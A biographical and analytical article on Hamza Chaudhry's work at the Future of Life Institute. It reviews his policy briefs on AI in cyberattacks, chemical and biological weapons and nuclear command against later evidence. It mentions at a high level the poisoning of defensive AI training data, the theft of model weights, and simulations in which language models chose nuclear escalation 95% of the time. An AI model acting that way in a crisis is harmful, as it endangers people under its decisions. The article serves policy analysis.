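# Hamza Chaudhry: career and work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute

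## Education and early work in global health and biosecurity

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry is AI and National Security Lead at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), through advocacy, research and grants. According to FLI's *Hamza Chaudhry* page, he works in Washington, where he leads grantmaking and contact with the federal government on AI and national security. His work there covers how AI affects weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, its use in military systems including nuclear command, and compute security, the protection of the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Data centres need protection partly because they store model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

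Before working on AI, Chaudhry wrote his university dissertations about pandemics and held jobs in global health and in biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental releases of dangerous organisms. The Future of Life Institute's page on *Muhammad Chaudhry* is about a different person, who is at UCL in London.

### The Future of Life Institute

MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started FLI in 2014. By 2023 it was best known for two public statements.

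The earlier one came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. FLI drew up a list of principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of the attendees supported. Some concern research culture, such as the principle that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Others concern the values that AI should respect or longer-term dangers, and one is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. The principles are not binding, but thousands of researchers later signed them.

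In an open letter in March 2023, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory paused. Some critics thought the request was unenforceable. Others, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, objected that FLI was drawing attention to speculative future systems and away from harms that existing ones already caused. The letter still made FLI one of the better-known organizations in AI policy just as Congress and federal agencies were taking up the subject.

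By early 2024, Chaudhry was FLI's US Policy Specialist. A policy specialist at a Washington nonprofit follows bills and agency rules, writes short briefs with recommendations, and meets the congressional staff and officials who might act on them. US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby for particular legislation, so much of the work is explaining and advising. Specialists also respond to requests for information, in which a US agency publicly asks for evidence and advice before it sets policy. Anyone may reply and the agency may ignore any reply, so a submission reliably shows what an organisation argued but is weak evidence that it had any effect.

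### London and Harvard

Chaudhry earned undergraduate and postgraduate degrees in international relations and policy at the London School of Economics (LSE), then a Master in Public Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. FLI gives no dates for these degrees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hamza Chaudhry* page lists the same degrees in wording so close to FLI's that both texts must come from one original, probably Chaudhry's own.

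The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published an older and more informative biography, *Hamza Tariq Chaudhry*, while he was still a candidate for the Harvard degree. NTI reports that both of his LSE dissertations dealt with how the world's institutions would respond to a global pandemic, so his interest in the subject goes back at least to his undergraduate years. It also credits him with organising the first "Future of Humanity Summit" at LSE, as well as conferences, protests and research on social activism in London and Pakistan. It mentions earlier work at two Washington think tanks, the Wilson Center and the Hudson Institute, but does not say what he did at either.

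One of the few available dates is for the summit. The Live Forever Club's event listing, *LSE Future of Humanity Summit*, gives the date as 27 March 2021 and lists panels on climate change, the perils of AI, the threats of synthetic biology and strategies for preventing extinction. It does not name the organisers, but the title and university match. If this is the same event, Chaudhry was including AI and engineered pandemics in the same programme well before he worked on AI professionally.

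At Harvard he held a Gleitsman Leadership Fellowship, and NTI describes him as the first Pakistani to receive one. The fellowship is for students and is separate from the Gleitsman Activist Award, a $150,000 prize that Harvard's Center for Public Leadership also gives and whose winners include Nelson Mandela and Malala Yousafzai. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Gleitsman Leadership Fellowship* page, applicants to the school write about their commitment to social activism, and a committee interviews the finalists. Fellows receive a need-based scholarship, a stipend, and a non-credit year of seminars, retreats and mentoring. The estate of Alan L. Gleitsman, who hoped that publicity for activists would inspire others, funds the program. It gave $20 million in 2007, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Gleitsman Program for Leadership in Social Change* page. The fellowship therefore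 reflects Chaudhry's record as an organiser more than any expertise in biology or security.

### Posts and research fellowships

Chaudhry lists four early positions in a profile he wrote just after leaving Harvard, under the name HTC, on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited time and money. He says he worked on global health at the Council on Foreign Relations and on biosecurity at NTI, and held fellowships at a "Cambridge Existential Risk Institute" and a "Swiss Existential Risk Institute". An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Outside sources confirm the NTI and Cambridge positions.

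Chaudhry was a summer intern at NTI, which the profile leaves out. He helped the biological policy team with research and running meetings in three areas. The first was the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The second was the Global Biosecurity Dialogue, a series of meetings at which governments and experts work on biosecurity commitments. The third was global catastrophic biological risks, meaning outbreaks so severe that governments could not contain the damage even by working together. NTI does not give the year of the internship.

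The first edition of the Index, in October 2019, ranked the United States first in the world. Within three years, more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19. The ranking measured laboratories, plans and legal powers, which a government can have and still use badly.

Chaudhry himself is the source for his time with the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank and membership organisation. Thomas Bollyky directs its Global Health Program, which produces briefings, articles and an online magazine, *Think Global Health*. Chaudhry gives neither a job title nor dates, and NTI does not mention his time with the Council, perhaps because it came later.

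The Cambridge body's proper name is the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). According to the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* page, it is a network of academics and students at the university, and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had given nearly $750,000 towards its fellowship by July 2022. The fellowship brought students and junior researchers to Cambridge for ten weeks of summer research, with a stipend, all expenses covered, and access to a network of researchers, policymakers and grantmakers, according to the EA Forum's *CERI SRF '22* page.

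Chaudhry was in the 2022 group of CERI fellows, and Catherine Rhodes was his mentor. Aldred (2022), in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*, lists his talk at the closing symposium on 5 September 2022 as "Reimagining epidemic sovereignty: Rethinking global health governance of catastrophic biological risks". Aldred adds that CERI cared more about training future researchers than about the direct effect of their summer work, so it makes sense to read the fellows' projects mainly as training.

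In other projects that summer, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explains in *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) that cheaper synthesis speeds up the development of vaccines and drugs but could also let someone rebuild an eliminated pathogen such as smallpox. Policy specialists call such technology dual-use, and much biosecurity work aims to keep the benefits while making harmful use difficult. Peter Rautenbach studied how technical flaws in machine learning could raise the risk of nuclear weapons use if armed forces built it into early warning and command systems. Chaudhry later worked on this subject at FLI.

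The Swiss programme, which works on the same model, was properly called the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and has since been renamed Pivotal Research. *Announcing the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) 2023 Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week fellowship in Geneva, from 3 July to 27 August 2023, with a preference that year for people interested in governance. Chaudhry does not say which year he attended or what he worked on.

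### Epidemic sovereignty

The dissertations and the Cambridge project share the idea of epidemic sovereignty, which NTI defines as the notion that states have sovereign control over their epidemic responses. This is roughly right as a description of the law. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may amount to an international emergency. WHO can then ask questions and offer help. If the government declines, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough. It cannot send in investigators without consent or order a government to close a laboratory or a market. If one government stayed silent about a catastrophic pathogen for a few weeks, every other country could suffer serious harm.

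*What if states don't listen?*, an essay on the EA Forum, turns this into a criticism of the whole field of existential risk. It is almost certainly Chaudhry's, because the author describes it as an edited excerpt from the first draft of a paper called "Reimagining 'Epidemic Sovereignty'", whose full title nearly repeats that of the Cambridge talk. The essay, an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism, starts from the common view that reducing existential risk is a global public good that extends across generations. People benefit from such a good whether or not they helped pay for it, so each state is tempted to leave the cost to others. The author argues that many strategies for reducing these risks are "completely unworkable without some restriction of state sovereignty", that the community has relatively neglected this problem, and that it belongs at the centre of research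 into global priorities.

The diagnosis has considerable support. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States walked away from negotiations to create an inspection system. It is less clear how broadly the claim applies, because some useful measures don't infringe on sovereignty. One is the DNA screening that Pálya and Delaney studied, since companies can check their customers' orders voluntarily or because their own government requires it.

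It is also unclear who would do the restricting. States have occasionally given up the right to refuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the inspected country may not refuse, but no member has ever made such a demand. Stronger powers might even make outbreaks harder to detect. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days. A government that also expected compulsory inspections would have one more reason to conceal an outbreak. Paying countries that report early may address that problem better than coercion.

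Later events have strengthened the diagnosis and made the remedy look less likely. In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation prompted by the worst pandemic in a century, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that reaffirms national sovereignty. It denies the WHO secretariat any authority to direct national laws or to impose travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns.

### Publications that remain untraced

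In his forum profile, Chaudhry also reports co-authoring work in *Foreign Affairs* and the *Lancet* and for the United Nations. FLI says more loosely that outlets including these have "featured" his work. None of the available sources (FLI, the Federation of American Scientists and Chaudhry's profile) gives a title, date or co-author, and the three items have not been traced, so it is unclear what they add to his record. The *Lancet* publishes both large research studies and short letters, and a United Nations credit could mean anything from a chapter in a flagship report to a written comment. The traceable work from these years is the Cambridge talk and the forum essay, neither of which was reviewed by a journal.

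Chaudhry wrote in the profile that he was about to move to Washington and was exploring work beyond health, in biosecurity and AI security policy, especially where the two meet. His long-term goal was to work with the US government on these questions.

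## The move to AI policy: briefs on cyber, chemical and biological threats, 2023 to 2024

FLI gives no start date for Chaudhry, but he had joined by 10 October 2023, when it published the first dated work under his name. A February 2024 filing gives his title as US Policy Specialist. Writing on the EA Forum as HTC, he described his job as dealing with different parts of the US government on AI policy and on risks from other technologies. During this period, two briefs and a response to a request for information covered cyber, chemical and biological threats, and another brief from 2023 covered nuclear weapons.

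In *The Case for AI Adaptation*, an essay posted on 30 May 2023, Chaudhry assumed that developers would build powerful AI that works as intended and release it with good intentions. Even then, he argued, most people would not share in the benefits right away, and in the meantime economic disruption could hurt hundreds of millions of people outside the United States and Western Europe who had no part in building it. He took the word "adaptation" from climate policy, where it means preparing for changes that are coming anyway. He and his co-author wrote the FLI briefs for American officials in terms of US security and competitiveness, without the essay's concern for poorer countries.

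### AI convergence

All the briefs are based on the idea of AI convergence, FLI's term for AI amplifying the dangers of other technologies. FLI argues on its *AI Convergence* page that policy experts have usually studied nuclear, biological and cyber risks one at a time, as if they hardly affected each other, and that this no longer works because AI can combine with any of them.

FLI distinguishes two kinds of convergence. In "convergence by technology", an AI system directly helps someone do something dangerous, such as find a flaw in a hospital's software. In "convergence by security environment", AI changes relations between states in a way that makes another weapon more dangerous. For example, a government might be more tempted to release a pathogen if forged videos made it harder to establish who had released it.

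The distinction seems to be Chaudhry's own. While still looking for work in Washington, he proposed the labels "convergence by technology" and "convergence by risk environment" in a forum comment. They differ from FLI's labels by one word. The cyber, chemical and biological briefs deal almost entirely with convergence by technology.

The idea is useful to officials because agencies that each handle one type of weapon may miss what AI does to all of them, and many of the briefs' recommendations amount to adding AI to an existing plan or rulebook. But the idea doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger. Search engines also helped people with harmful projects, and governments didn't require licenses for them. The case for strong measures depends on the size of AI's effect, which researchers have to measure separately for each danger.

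### The cyber brief

*Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Chaudhry and his FLI colleague Landon Klein, describes four threats. The PDF names both authors, while the web version, *Cybersecurity and AI* (2023), credits only the Future of Life Institute.

- **Attacks on infrastructure.** Hospitals, power and water companies, telephone networks and banks run on connected systems, and AI lowers the skill an attacker needs to break into them.
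- **Manipulation of key people.** AI can write convincing personalised messages that trick people into giving up passwords or secrets. Attackers could aim these at senior officials, or at a foreign leader in the hope of provoking a military response.
- **Theft from AI companies.** A rival state that stole model weights would skip the cost of developing the model and could remove its safeguards.
- **Unreliable AI in cyber defence.** An attacker who tampers with a defensive system's training data can cause it to miss intrusions. A system that is able to strike back might hit an ally or escalate a conflict.

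The paper proposes minimum security requirements for AI companies, like those for high-risk biology laboratories and national nuclear laboratories. These would cover the number of security staff, outside evaluations and red-team tests, in which friendly experts play the attacker. The paper also calls for standards for AI before anyone uses it to defend critical industries, and for including AI in the government's cyber plans. The White House's July 2023 plan for carrying out its cybersecurity strategy did not mention AI, although the strategy itself did.

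The brief offers little evidence. It cites no source for its statement that AI systems had already had some success against infrastructure, or for a "straw poll" in which most top cybersecurity experts doubted that the leading AI companies could protect their technology. When FLI reused this passage in its February 2024 filing, it left out the poll and attributed the doubt to "several" experts rather than most.

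Chaudhry and Klein forecast that AI would make hacking easier, and that AI systems would start hacking on their own initiative "in the near-term". The forecast of easier hacking has held up well, despite the thin evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

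The paper treats AI in cyber defence almost wholly as a source of new weaknesses and pays less attention to the benefits for defenders. A model that finds flaws is as useful to the people who repair software as to those who attack it. Anthropic restricted its release to try to give defenders a head start. Whether that works depends on how fast hospitals and water companies install repairs, and many are slow.

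### The chemical and biological brief

The second brief, dated 27 February 2024, is closer to Chaudhry's training. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) separate the risks of specialised scientific software from those of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The specialised software can help design toxins or alter pathogens. Large language models can give untrained people access to dangerous knowledge and help them deceive suppliers or laboratories.

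Their main example of the first class is an experiment with drug-discovery software. A Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons asked a company to examine how someone might misuse its tools. In under six hours on an ordinary computer, the software listed 40,000 molecules it predicted would be toxic. The list included known chemical weapons and thousands of new compounds, most of which were not on any government watch list.

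Chaudhry and Klein write that the software found "40,000 toxins", which overstates the result. The company made none of the molecules, so the list is a set of predictions, some of which are surely wrong. A weapon also has to be manufactured, stored and spread. Chaudhry and Klein accept that these steps matter and argue that language models make them easier, but the experiment did not test that. It did show that a watch list of known chemicals offers little protection against new ones.

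For language models, the brief relies on an exercise at MIT in which students without a technical background questioned chatbots for an hour. The students got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and some information about how to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots added. The sourcing is weaker still for the claim that AI could help direct biological weapons at particular ethnic groups, for which the brief cites a commentary in the *National Review*.

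Four of the recommendations are specific to AI models and the laboratories and suppliers around them:

- **Evaluations.** Developers should have to test general-purpose models for their ability to help with chemical weapons, and pass minimum audits before launch.
- **Model weights.** Developers should restrict access to the weights of any system that could help discover dangerous toxins, because nobody can recall weights after publication.
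- **Training data.** Companies should keep hazardous information out of training, and the government should create new classification levels for it.
- **Customer screening.** Firms that make DNA to order should check both the customer and the order, and should make sure that they are corresponding with a person and not an AI system.

Chaudhry and Klein also want the rules for dual-use biology research to cover AI, and they want more spending on detecting and responding to outbreaks. The proposal on training data is the hardest to carry out because much of the relevant science is already in journals. Classifying it would also hinder the researchers who develop vaccines and treatments. Screening DNA orders works wherever the customer's knowledge comes from, so its value does not depend on how dangerous chatbots turn out to be.

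### Later evidence on biological misuse

The brief cites a preliminary report by RAND, an American research organisation, to support the claim that chatbots give access to hazardous information. RAND had already published the full results, which count against that claim. Its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced them on 25 January, a month before the brief came out.

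In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of researchers play terrorists or other attackers and plan a biological attack. The 12 main teams, of three people each, were split evenly across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. They worked for seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person. Three extra teams, with less biology experience, also had a language model.

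Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 on its biology and on its practical operation. The combined score was the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean suits the subject because an attack fails if either part fails. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. The models produced some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information already on the internet.

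The study had only four internet-only teams, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the researchers thought differences between teams probably mattered more than access to AI. It also tested models from summer 2023. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating this result and a similar one as conclusive. The brief could fairly have included the same objection, but leaving the result out gave officials a one-sided picture.

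A larger test followed two years later, in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on biology tasks with or without language models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that chatbots had "substantially lowered" the bar of expertise, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Laboratory work takes manual skill and practice as well as the explanations a chatbot can give.

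Other researchers at RAND have moved towards Chaudhry and Klein's position. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples of model answers to argue that the models can already guide a motivated user. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents and found that they could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software. This links the brief's two classes of risk, because someone who cannot use the software may be able to ask an agent to run it. Neither study measured whether this help improves people's laboratory work, and the trial with novices provides little evidence about people who already have some training. The brief was premature about the chatbots of 2024, but its call for compulsory testing looks stronger than the evidence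 it gave.

### The filing to CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had asked for comments on "secure by design" software, in which the maker builds in security rather than leaving customers to add it. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software*, dated 19 February 2024, lists the US Policy Team as author and Chaudhry as the point of contact. How much he wrote is unknown, but the sections on threats repeat much of the cyber brief, often word for word.

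FLI organised its advice to CISA under four principles: protecting American AI models from theft and tampering, preventing the use of AI in cyberattacks, strengthening the requirements for AI in cyber defence, and standardising the vocabulary of AI security.

The new material is a technical proposal for "provably safe" AI, which FLI condensed from a 2023 paper by its president, Max Tegmark, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Developers usually test a system on many cases and hope that the rest go well. Tegmark and Omohundro want a mathematical proof that a system obeys a written specification in every case. Their scheme has several layers:

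1. A program carries a proof that running it will satisfy the specification.
2. The chip checks the proof and refuses to run any program without a valid one.
3. "Provable contracts" extend the check to physical actions, so that a drone or a machine in a factory acts only after secure hardware has confirmed that the action complies.
4. "Meta-contracts" set the rules for changing the other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

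FLI called a system that meets its specification in this way "provably compliant." People could not write most of the necessary proofs by hand, so the plan relies on AI to find them. A much simpler program then checks each proof, so the user can trust the result without trusting the AI that produced it.

AI systems have since become good at writing such proofs for ordinary software, which supports part of the plan. Writing the specification is harder. A programmer can define exactly what it means for a program to stay within its own memory, but nobody can yet define exactly what it means for a chatbot never to help a poisoner, because the same chemistry answer may be harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another. A proof also covers only the world as the specification describes it. FLI told CISA that the research "serves as proof of concept" that securing AI by design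 is feasible, but the paper proposed a research programme and did not demonstrate a secure advanced AI system.

FLI also asked CISA to require registration of large training runs and to set up, or support, a licensing system. CISA mostly issues voluntary guidance and had no general power to license AI developers, so these requests were better suited to Congress.

### Registration, licensing and liability

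The same broad proposals recur through this work. Under registration, a company would tell the government before acquiring large amounts of computing power for training and again before carrying out the training. It would also have to know who its customers are, as banks do. Under licensing, a company could release an advanced system only after independent auditors had found it safe, secure and reliable. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its system helped cause even if the developer had taken reasonable care. The cyber brief and the CISA filing contain all of these proposals, while the chemical and biological brief includes registration, liability and audits but no licensing.

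These were FLI's positions more than Chaudhry's own. In October 2023, Encode Justice and FLI made the case for licensing to congressional leaders in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). At a Senate forum the same month, Tegmark recommended mandatory cybersecurity standards, a central federal agency and developer liability, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025).

The argument for them is that companies know far more about their systems than the government does, and that other people suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong. Critics objected to much milder measures. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, Americans for Prosperity warned in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023) that such a broad expansion of oversight could hold back a useful technology. The libertarian magazine *Reason*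 collected similar complaints, including that the order treated computing power, a neutral technology, as a dangerous resource.

Licensing also tends to favour large companies, which can afford auditors and lawyers, and OpenAI's chief executive had suggested it to Congress in May 2023. In 2023 auditors had few agreed tests to apply. A fixed computing-power threshold for registration also catches fewer dangerous systems each year, because developers keep learning to do more with less. Strict liability doesn't require officials to approve products in advance, but it is hard to apply when a criminal has used an AI system along with many other tools, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

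Meta argued that publishing model weights improves safety, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported. Outsiders can then study a model and find its faults, and small companies and universities can use it without depending on a few suppliers. But publication is irreversible, as Chaudhry and Klein point out, and this matters most for a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. However, a restriction in the United States would not stop Chinese developers, who now publish many of the best open models.

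Registration came closest to becoming policy. Biden's order required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their red-team tests. Companies also had to report how they protected their model weights, but the order set no minimum standard like the one in the cyber brief. The order was issued 20 days after that brief and followed months of drafting, so the brief is very unlikely to have caused it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for regular reporting.

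Some of the narrower proposals lasted longer:

| Proposal | US policy by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Registration of large training runs | In force in part from 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Licensing after independent audits | No federal law |
| Strict liability for developers | No federal law |
| Restrictions on publishing model weights | Rejected under Biden in 2024 for lack of evidence; the Trump administration encouraged open models |
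| Testing for chemical and biological dangers | A federal institute tests models by voluntary agreement |
| Screening of DNA orders | A condition of federal research funding under a 2024 framework, which Trump ordered officials to revise in May 2025 |
| Security standards for AI in infrastructure | Voluntary federal guidelines from 2024 |

In September 2025, California went further than the federal government by requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, including how they secure unreleased model weights, and to report serious incidents. It did not require developers to have a licence.

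## The 2023 brief on AI and nuclear weapons, and how it has fared

FLI published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* on 14 November 2023, a month after the cyber brief. In it, Chaudhry and Klein (2023) describe four ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Armed forces could build AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. AI could help a country find its enemy's hidden missiles. Attackers could use AI to break into command systems, and AI-made disinformation could mislead leaders in a crisis. Chaudhry and Klein give the most space to the first danger.

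### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and systems a country uses to warn, direct and control its nuclear forces. In the United States it includes the satellites and radars that detect a missile launch, the command centres that assess the warning, the links between the president and advisers, and the radio systems that carry an order to submarines, bombers and missile crews. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme.

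Herbert Lin, who studies technology and national security at Stanford, explains that a president's order to launch nuclear weapons passes down a human chain of command. His article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), has the same main title as the brief. Machines already do much of the work before that order. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. Agahi also notes that the United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so the Pentagon has to decide where AI belongs in it.

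### The argument against AI in nuclear command

Chaudhry and Klein begin with training data. AI systems learn from examples, and countries have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, both times in 1945. They conclude that AI would make even more errors in nuclear matters than in other fields. The lack of data affects some tasks more than others. US satellites have watched missile tests and space launches for over fifty years, so developers have many examples of what a launch looks like. But they have no examples of a large nuclear attack, or of what a rival leader intends by a launch in a crisis, and would have to rely on simulations built on guesses.

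Next, Chaudhry and Klein write that studies suggest people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system that reported an enemy launch, whether or not it was right. Psychologists call this automation bias. The brief's only source for this claim is a BBC News article about trust in machines, which is thin support for a prediction about trained officers. One counterexample is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in September 1983 reported a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. But Petrov knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. An officer might find it harder to doubt a system that had been right for years.

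Third, nobody could check the AI's conclusion in time. Researchers still cannot reliably trace how an advanced model reaches an answer. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut that to less than ten.

The last step is artificial escalation, in which a conflict worsens because rival AI systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. One country's system classifies a troop movement as a threat and recommends raising the alert level. The other country's system detects the higher alert and recommends the same. Commanders on each side could slow down, but they follow the recommendations because they expect the other side to act at machine speed and fear falling behind.

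FLI had dramatised this in a July 2023 short film, *Artificial Escalation*. It is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both put AI throughout their NC3 to give commanders better information and more time, and a crisis runs out of control. People take part in the decisions but keep deferring to the machines. The accompanying essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘Artificial Escalation’*, compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, but rival armed forces have no shared body that can impose a pause on both of them.

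The film is fiction, and the brief offers no experiment on artificial escalation. Simulations now provide some evidence. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That is a reason not to let such models make decisions about nuclear weapons, though no country is known to have done so.

### A false launch warning

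In November 1979, for example, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer in the US warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning within minutes.

Lin argues that an AI system judging the same data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape reproduces what the sensors would show in one. Suppose the mistake happened again, with AI combining all the sensor data into a single assessment:

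1. The AI reports with 99% confidence that missiles will land in 25 minutes.
2. The officers on duty have seen it identify hundreds of test launches correctly. Their screens show its summary and not the separate radar and satellite readings, so they pass the warning on.
3. The president joins the call with 15 minutes left. Advisers explain that the attack will destroy American missiles in their silos unless they are launched first. Nobody can say why the AI is so confident.
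4. The president decides.

The system has kept a "human in the loop" because the president made the decision, but everything the president knew about the attack came from the same faulty assessment.

The 99% figure is also misleading because real attacks are so rare. If a real attack happened once in a thousand years, a warning system that never missed an attack and gave a false alarm only once every ten years would still produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. Without other evidence, any given warning would be about 99% likely to be false.

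Chaudhry and Klein propose meaningful human control, which requires that people understand each step of a use of force and can really decide it, not merely approve a machine's output. In the example, the officers at the second step would have the authority to stop the warning there. As a safeguard, they would also see the original readings and call the stations, which would give them information that had not passed through the AI. Lin notes that AI could still help by resolving conflicting signals faster, which would leave people more time to think.

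### Hidden missiles, cyberattacks and disinformation

AI surveillance poses a danger even if no one puts AI into NC3. Russia and China put some of their missiles on mobile launchers because these are hard to find. If some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack, a country can retaliate afterwards and has no need to fire early. If AI could track every launcher, that country might build more weapons, or fire its missiles in a crisis before it lost them. Chaudhry and Klein point out that merely believing a rival can do this may be enough to prompt either response. Shanahan and Lin both describe the same danger for submarines, the hardest nuclear forces to find, so this part of the brief has strong support from other specialists.

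On cyberattacks, the brief mostly applies the earlier cyber brief to nuclear forces. It adds that attackers could corrupt AI inside NC3 by tampering with its training data. On disinformation, it argues that a convincing fake video of a leader ordering a strike might provoke a nuclear response before anyone could check it. A video alone seems unlikely to do that, because a government would also look for missiles on its radars. Fakes could more plausibly worsen an existing crisis. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

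### The recommendations and Directive 3000.09

Chaudhry and Klein make six recommendations to the US government:

1. Prohibit AI in the riskiest military decisions or limit it very tightly, and require meaningful human control at every step of nuclear decision-making.
2. Require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal use of force, including with conventional weapons.
3. Renounce first strikes, meaning a promise never to start a nuclear conflict, and expand crisis hotlines with adversaries.
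4. Lead other countries in setting standards, and strengthen the treaties and norms against nuclear weapons.
5. Audit, red-team and stress-test AI systems before buying them for military use.
6. Fund research on managing the risks of AI in NC3, including ways to reduce deference to machines and to verify intelligence.

They also repeat FLI's call for auditing and licensing of advanced civilian AI.

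The second recommendation covers conventional weapons because a nuclear war would probably escalate from a conventional one. It is also a criticism of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Chaudhry and Klein object that the Pentagon could read "appropriate" as permitting very little judgment, and that its leaders can change the directive at any time.

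The first objection describes the directive fairly. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), human judgment in this sense does not mean manual control. A person may assess the area and decide to use a weapon that then operates autonomously. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement for an urgent military need.

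"Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", though. The brief asks the government to set criteria but gives only a general idea of what they should be. Lin thinks both phrases are useful even without firm definitions, because they make officials ask what the human is supposed to do. A strict rule for all lethal force would also be hard to apply to a ship's missile defences, which have only seconds to fire.

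Recent fighting shows how much the rule would require. By AI Frontiers' count, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, about one every four minutes. People may still have checked them, since many teams can work at once. But critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

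The proposal to renounce first strikes has little to do with AI and has long divided specialists. Supporters say it would give rivals less reason to fire early in a confusing crisis. Opponents say it would worry allies who rely on American nuclear protection and that adversaries wouldn't believe it. The Biden administration considered and rejected such a promise in 2022. Hotlines are less controversial, but they work only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

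### Where specialists disagree

Shanahan, Lin and AI Frontiers address the general case against AI in nuclear command and were not replying to the brief. All three support leaving the launch decision to people, but they differ over which uses of AI deserve attention.

Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, arms-control monitoring and the safety of warheads. He worries most about AI outside NC3. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports, and the summary might reach officials who are planning nuclear options and do not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports those options. A ban on AI in NC3 would not address this problem, but the brief's procurement tests would address some of it because they apply to AI for any military purpose.

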